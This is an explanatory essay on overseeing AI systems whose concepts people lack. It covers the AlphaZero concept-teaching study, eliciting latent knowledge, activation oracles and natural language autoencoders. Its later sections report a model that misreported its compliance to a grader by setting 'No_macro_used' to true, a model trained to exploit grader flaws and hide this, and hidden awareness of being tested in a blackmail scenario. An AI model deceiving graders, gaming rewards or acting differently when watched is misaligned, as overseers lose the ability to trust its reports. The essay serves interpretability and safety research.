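In another baseline puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. Players usually avoid advancing these pawns because doing so exposes the king. The grandmaster had chosen an immediate attack on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance was "not natural".

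In the test phase, the player found two of AlphaZero's moves for this concept, both with a bishop. One forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White acts elsewhere. The other stops a White pawn advance and brings Black's pieces to better squares.

The grandmaster's comments suggest that the player appreciated these plans. But a player who had learned nothing would go from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 by chance about 21% of the time. It is also hard to say what the player learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, and much of good chess fits that description. They admit that what the examples have in common may not be immediately clear.

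To narrow down the new concept's meaning, Schut and colleagues linked it to known concepts using statistical relationships between their vectors. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The strongest links were to space and to recapturing pieces. Both make sense for these puzzles, but the full network contains 29% of all possible links. A typical concept therefore has hundreds, and researchers can probably find a few that fit almost any puzzle. Schut also worries that describing new ideas only through familiar ones may make every concept look like a recombination of old ones.

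### A concept that didn't transfer

Another concept is giving up material for space and more active pieces. In a baseline puzzle where White is a pawn down, the grandmaster correctly chose to advance a pawn on the king's side. The grandmaster understood the general plan but missed a later queen move that AlphaZero included in it.

In the test phase, AlphaZero again chose a pawn advance over recovering material. The grandmaster considered the advance but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero had searched further ahead and rated the rook as badly placed on its new square. Schut concludes that the player did not learn the concept, and suggests that the concept may take more examples to learn or be inherently difficult.

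Schut attributes many of the differences between AlphaZero and the players to how much weight each gives to known ideas. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these principles still influence what grandmasters consider. AlphaZero never learned them, so it gives up material or leaves its king exposed more readily. This explanation fits the failed puzzle well, because the player saw AlphaZero's move and understood its purpose but valued the material more. If the explanation is right, some of these "new concepts" are different judgements about when old concepts apply.

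### Does better play show that the player has the concept?

The study had no comparison group, and the players did not attempt puzzles for concepts they hadn't studied. Schut acknowledges in the thesis that the players may therefore have learned something more general than the concepts, such as to look for the kinds of moves that engines tend to play.

A general change of this sort could produce gains as large as those observed. Suppose each puzzle has three plausible moves, and the most natural-looking one is never AlphaZero's. A player choosing among them at random would solve 4 of 12 on average. A player who noticed during the lesson that the natural move is always wrong would choose between the other two and solve 6 of 12 on average, without learning any of the three concepts. The second grandmaster improved by three puzzles and the third by two.

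Schut and colleagues reply that top players already look for unusual moves and work with engines every day, so the lesson is less likely to have changed their approach in this way. This is plausible, but the four players found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves at the start, so a general shift in approach could still have improved their scores considerably. The researchers could have measured this effect by having each player try some of another player's puzzles before and after the lesson, without seeing the solutions. If players improved as much on those puzzles as on their own, the individual concepts would have contributed nothing.

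The scoring can also understate or overstate what a player has understood, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A player who chose an equally good move got no credit. Schut observed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their test-phase comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong. In the failed example, however, the player got full credit for a baseline move while missing part of the plan behind it.

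Even a perfect score would show only that a player can find certain moves. Schut and colleagues give a beak as an example of a concept, and note that someone who grasps it can identify beaks in birds. The grandmasters never had to identify the chess concepts in this way. The researchers could have mixed up new puzzles from three concepts and asked the players to sort them into groups. Correct sorting should distinguish players who have the concepts from those who have only learned to play more like an engine. This would also help where nobody can put a concept into words, since the players wouldn't have to name the groups.

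A stricter test would check whether the player has learned the concept that the vector encodes. Researchers could remove the vector from AlphaZero's activations and find some positions where this changes its choice of move and others where it doesn't. They would then ask a trained player to tell the two kinds apart. Success would be good evidence of a match. By comparison, the expert panels that interpreted medical images only had to agree on a plausible description.

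Schut argues that if the aim is to help people play better, it doesn't matter much whether they learn AlphaZero's concept or another useful idea inspired by its games. This is reasonable for a chess coach, but it means the players' improvement is evidence that the lessons were useful, and only indirect evidence of what the vectors encode.

### Larger studies and learning from ordinary play

Both the published study and the thesis call the experiment a proof of concept and recommend a larger one. The players studied 13 concepts, about 10% of those found, according to the thesis, so researchers could continue with the rest. Schut also suggests letting players test their own ideas against AlphaZero. In the failed example, the grandmaster could have played the rejected line and seen what was wrong with Black's rook move, which a printed solution may not make clear.

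The method may also apply outside chess. A LessWrong summary, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, compares it with research that finds directions in other networks by contrasting pairs of inputs. It cites Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on systems more capable than people, because they don't depend on human labels. The AlphaZero study supports part of this argument, since its researchers found the vectors without labels, but they had much more difficulty establishing what the vectors encode.

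People can also learn from game programs without concept vectors. After AlphaGo played move 37, Go players could study the game and try similar ideas themselves. Chess players have done the same with AlphaZero's games, and the book *Game Changer* analyses some of the plans that AlphaZero often used. Schut and colleagues cite early research on whether chess players are adopting these ideas.

If people played such moves more often, that would show that they copy the programs, but not that they understand why the moves work. Schut writes that professional players now memorise engines' ideas and steer games towards positions that are hard for an unprepared opponent. Some use body language or thinking time to suggest that they are still following their preparation.

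Memorising is easiest near the start of a game, where the same positions recur. To distinguish memorising from understanding, researchers could compare games from before and after a program became available, looking only at positions that had never occurred before. If Go or chess players began to choose the program's kind of move in those positions, they would have learned something more general than a list of moves.

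## Supervising systems whose concepts people lack

When a grandmaster can't see the point of one of AlphaZero's moves, a chess engine can still calculate whether the move is good. People who oversee a general-purpose AI system often have no comparable way to check its decisions. Suppose a model that manages a power grid recommends shutting down a substation. Ablating one feature reverses the recommendation, but engineers see nothing in common among that feature's top-activating samples. The feature could encode an early sign of equipment failure that engineers have never noticed, or a quirk of the training data. If the engineers follow the recommendation, they may never find out whether the substation would have failed.

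### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that controls a vault to protect a diamond. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good.

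Suppose a model predicts the video from a camera pointed at a diamond, and people use its predictions to judge plans for protecting the diamond. A plan can look good because the diamond stays safe, or because someone tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place after the diamond is gone. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the model must represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report information that it represents but that its visible output leaves out.

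The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to answer. This training could produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

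| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

People can confidently label only the first two cases. Both reporters answer those correctly, so more examples of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

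Even an honest reporter needs a way to translate the predictor's model of the world into a person's. For example, a person thinks of the diamond as an object with a location, while the predictor might track what occupies each point in space. This case is easy because the reporter can search the points for the diamond. ARC considers the general problem of mapping an AI's model onto a person's to be the core difficulty.

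### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues propose ways to favour the direct translator and then look for a situation in which each one fails.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Someone operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and labels the result | The reporter simulates a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could invent |
| AI assistants teach people more science before they label | The predictor learns things that people couldn't learn at a similar cost |
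| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | That model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person is quicker, at least on the training questions |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | The predictor can tell early on that people will be fooled |
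| Penalise reporters that also work with other predictors | The reporter recognises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers for any other |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across situations | The reporter learns to look consistent |

Penalizing a reporter for waiting to answer can fail in subtle ways. A thief might first rig the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can't yet determine whether the theft will happen, but it can predict that people will see a diamond either way. A reporter penalized for waiting can output "safe" at that point.

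These counterexamples only have to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world. The counterexamples don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also think penalties for slow or inconsistent reporters might still work with the right training data. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

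Later experiments have mostly tested an easier problem, in which researchers know the truth that the model leaves out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes on prompts without "Bob", then applied them to prompts with it. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the truthful and untruthful cases, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging because the probes tracked the correct answer instead of what the model said. But people understood every question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would work for a concept people lack.

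### Will the concepts be familiar?

How hard ELK is in practice depends on what capable models represent. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a term from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, predicts that different learners will converge on similar concepts because some summaries of the world are more useful than others. For example, anyone predicting how a gas behaves will find temperature and pressure more useful than the positions of trillions of molecules.

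AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that different systems learn similar concepts. Its activations came to carry many human chess concepts even though it never saw a human game. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) also found that more capable language models are closer to vision models in terms of which items they represent as similar. However, the similarity score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and the probes used on AlphaZero tested only for concepts people already had. In a comparison of two speech models, just 3% of the features in HuBERT's last layer had a match in Whisper's.

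Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap to widen instead. They accept that it may have seemed to shrink as models approached human ability, but argue that models that surpass people will know things people don't. The gap need not widen for concepts that people can learn once shown them, as the grandmasters may have done. Christiano and colleagues worry about a more extreme case, where a model predicts society using principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs or wishes.

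*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) contains a small example of an unfamiliar meaning. When the researchers asked Google's small model Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. But the meaning is odd rather than incomprehensible, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing.

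A model may also do much of its computation without nameable features. A chess network can move its knights correctly without any feature that encodes the rule for knights, if many small computations together produce legal moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. The best evidence for this is indirect. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained, and hundreds of features in a speech model carried information about a single vowel. Better SAEs might explain more, though, and ablating or steering a single feature sometimes has large, specific effects.

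Teaching can help if people are able to learn a model's concepts, and new words can help if the concepts are definite but unfamiliar. If the model's knowledge is tacit, there may be nothing to name, and overseers would have to test what the whole computation does.

### Finding concepts and giving them names

Overseers first need to find the features that matter. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better suited to this than to acting on concepts that researchers have chosen in advance. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on activations. In another study, prompting and further training both steered a model towards a chosen concept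 better than an SAE did.

SAEs have done better when the task is to find an unknown concept. For example, researchers have used them to look for concepts that predict clicks on news headlines. An SAE provides thousands of candidates, whereas people must name a concept before they can train a probe for it.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar, such as surprise in a headline. Engineers at a power company could use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to discover that their model relies on, say, the age of an electrical transformer. If the feature encodes something the engineers have no word for, the SAE will still find a direction, but someone has to work out what it means.

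Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose creating new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people lack. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, on examples of preferred and rejected responses. The rest of the model stays the same, so its behaviour doesn't change unless someone uses the word.

To capture one of Gemma's own concepts, researchers had it answer each question several times and score its answers. They then trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The new word also worked with "not", although the two had never been combined in training, and produced a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. But without the same test on the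 ordinary word "good", it is hard to tell how much of Gemma's own standard the new word captures.

A new word lets people refer to a concept without understanding it. In the follow-up study, the researchers therefore asked Gemma to describe its new words. They checked the descriptions with a plug-in test, which replaces the word in a prompt with its description and measures whether the model behaves the same way. The score is

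$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

where $x$ is the measured behaviour, $x_{\text{base}}$ its usual value and $x_{\text{train}}$ its value in the training examples. For "lack", the shift from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences closes 65% of the gap to the 1.2 sentences in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
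|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma used the new word for "frequent use of 'like'" correctly but described it poorly, so a model can apply a concept that it can't explain well. An inaccurate description could also score well. Gemma wrote in one description that the new word for wrong answers stands for incomplete, incoherent or meaningless answers, sometimes just random characters. The training examples were intentionally incorrect answers, not gibberish, but an instruction based on that description would still produce many wrong answers. As with steering, the score can change in the same way whether the concept is "wrong" or "incoherent".

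The plug-in test doesn't require anyone to know what a word means, so researchers could use it on unfamiliar concepts. They would still have to decide which aspects of the responses to compare, whereas for these seven concepts they knew in advance what to measure.

### Models that describe activations

Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training questions had known answers. For example, if the other model had a hidden instruction to be formal, the correct answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" was "formal".

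They then tested these oracles on models with planted secrets. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for examining a model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier technique scored 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, so what it learned carried over to new situations.

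Planted secrets are a good test because the answer doesn't appear in the text the model reads. Many other tests can be answered from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined benchmarks with questions such as which currency a country uses. A model that received only the original text scored 0.64 on average, the same as a model trained to read activations. With another model family, the text-only model scored higher, 0.68 to 0.61.

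A model that reads activations can pass an evaluation by reconstructing the input text and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate. Li and colleagues tested models that knew facts the examined model did not, and found that these models often reported their own knowledge. An overseer could then receive a correct answer about the world that gives no information about the system being examined.

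Training on questions with known answers is impossible when nobody knows what an activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a substitute, which is to check whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how this works. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text into an estimate $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both for making the estimate close to the original. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

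$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are strong evidence because they don't depend on the autoencoder.

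The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering directions. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and editing related words changed the rhyme about half the time.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Suppose a verbaliser always describes one activation about cats as "baking", one about dogs as "sailing" and one about horses as "chess". The reconstructor can learn this code and rebuild all three activations perfectly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that the reconstruction test rewards text that is enough to identify an activation, even if the text describes it wrongly.

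Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so codes based on exact wording are unlikely. But a code that uses "making bread" to refer to cats would also pass, because the phrase still points to cats after rewording. The test shows that the meaning of the words carries the information, but it doesn't check whether that meaning is correct.

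The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment close to this example. Before the main training, the verbaliser and reconstructor normally learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The experimenters asked Claude for false guesses instead. After the main training, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from sincere guesses. Yet a judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. Training also made the autoencoder that started from sincere guesses less accurate, lowering its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

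The experiment used a small model and little training data. Many of the false descriptions quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction. Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were more accurate. The text supported 64% of their claims about general themes, but only 24% of their claims about specific details. Yet their reconstruction score (FVE) was lower, at 0.61, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more accurate descriptions.

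*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. Given the autoencoder's explanation, a monitoring model chose the true account of an activation over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the model chose the true one only 56–64% of the time.

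Some signs help distinguish true claims from false ones on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more often true, and that removing true claims usually hurts reconstruction more than removing false ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) changed the training to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. This limited the growth of unsupported claims in three model families while keeping the descriptions just as useful.

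All of these accuracy figures concern claims that researchers can check against the input text, unlike a claim such as "the model suspects a trick." *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that people who use these autoencoders still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. It is safer to treat a description as a hypothesis and look for other evidence, as in the Russian case.

### Teaching people, or training without understanding

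A model could also teach people its concepts. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw only example moves, whereas a language model could explain an idea, set exercises and adapt to a learner's mistakes. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim stress that learners must be able to grasp the concept from what they already understand.

An overseer can test such a lesson without knowing whether the concept is correct. If engineers have learned what the substation feature encodes, they should be able to predict which new situations will activate it. This test also protects against a plausible but false lesson, because it checks their predictions against the model's activations, not its explanations. The main obstacle is cost. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a future version of AlphaFold could be much more expensive to train if it also had to explain why each protein folds as it does.

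Weak-to-strong generalisation is an attempt to supervise a model without having to understand its concepts. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as a stand-in for human overseers and trained a stronger one on its imperfect labels. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the method has recovered half of the gap. In the experiments, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, when the training also encouraged it to favour its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels.

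This suggests that a strong model can use a weak supervisor's labels to work out the intended task without copying every error. Maia-2 is consistent with this, since it holds information that supports better moves than those of the beginners it imitates. But a student that learns to predict its supervisor's errors is a human simulator, and a more capable student may be better at this. The researchers could measure the problem because they had the correct answers, but the substation engineers would not know whether the model had learned to judge danger or to predict what engineers consider dangerous.

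### When a model has reason to mislead

Overseers often just ask a model what it thinks, as EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. This fails if the model gains by giving a false answer. During training, a version of Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the script could see that the variable was false, but the motive was much harder to confirm.

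A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning any suspicion that the scenario was staged, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in real use, and usually less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. On 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being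 tested.

These comparisons are useful for open-ended tasks because they require only a prediction of how the descriptions should change, not knowledge of what the model believes. But a more realistic prompt also looks less like a test, so the descriptions could be tracking the style of the text. The researchers also steered the model by adding a direction taken from a prompt in which it was told it was being tested. Descriptions of the altered activations then mentioned testing more often, as would happen if the verbaliser were simply reading the added direction.

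Planted deception allows a stricter test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. With the autoencoder's help, AI agents investigating the model could identify the cause of its behaviour, even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. At a later layer, however, the autoencoder's descriptions included specific odd habits but not the reason behind them. Researchers who knew the answer could tell that the reason was missing, but an overseer examining an unfamiliar model might not look beyond the habits.

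Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may be honest even when the model it examines is not, because its training rewards complete descriptions. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of that model, and a description can contain false claims and still allow reconstruction. The researchers also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

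A system can mislead its overseers without intending to. Suppose the vault's AI considers 100,000 plans, 1,000 of which tamper with the camera, and a reporter catches 99% of those, missing ten. If faked videos look better than real ones, the system will choose one of those ten, though they are only about 0.01% of the approved plans. A reporter's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its safety when a system searches for plans that the reporter approves.

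### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can rely on an AI's work without understanding its concepts. AI systems now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker works correctly, a proof it accepts establishes the theorem, even if the proof uses an idea that no mathematician has had or the system that wrote it is unreliable or trying to mislead.

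People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A careless definition can make a theorem trivial. For example, anything can be proved about "every whole number that is both even and odd", because no such number exists. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far easier than understanding a long proof.

People can't learn anything about the features that led a model to a proof by checking the proof. This may not matter to mathematicians who want to know whether the theorem is true, but an overseer learns little about how the system will behave on its next task.

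The method also works outside pure mathematics when people can state exactly what they want, such as a program that sorts any list correctly. "The diamond is in the vault" is harder to state formally because it describes the physical world. A formal statement about the camera's output would be easier to write, but a system could prove that the camera will show a diamond and still let a thief take the real one.
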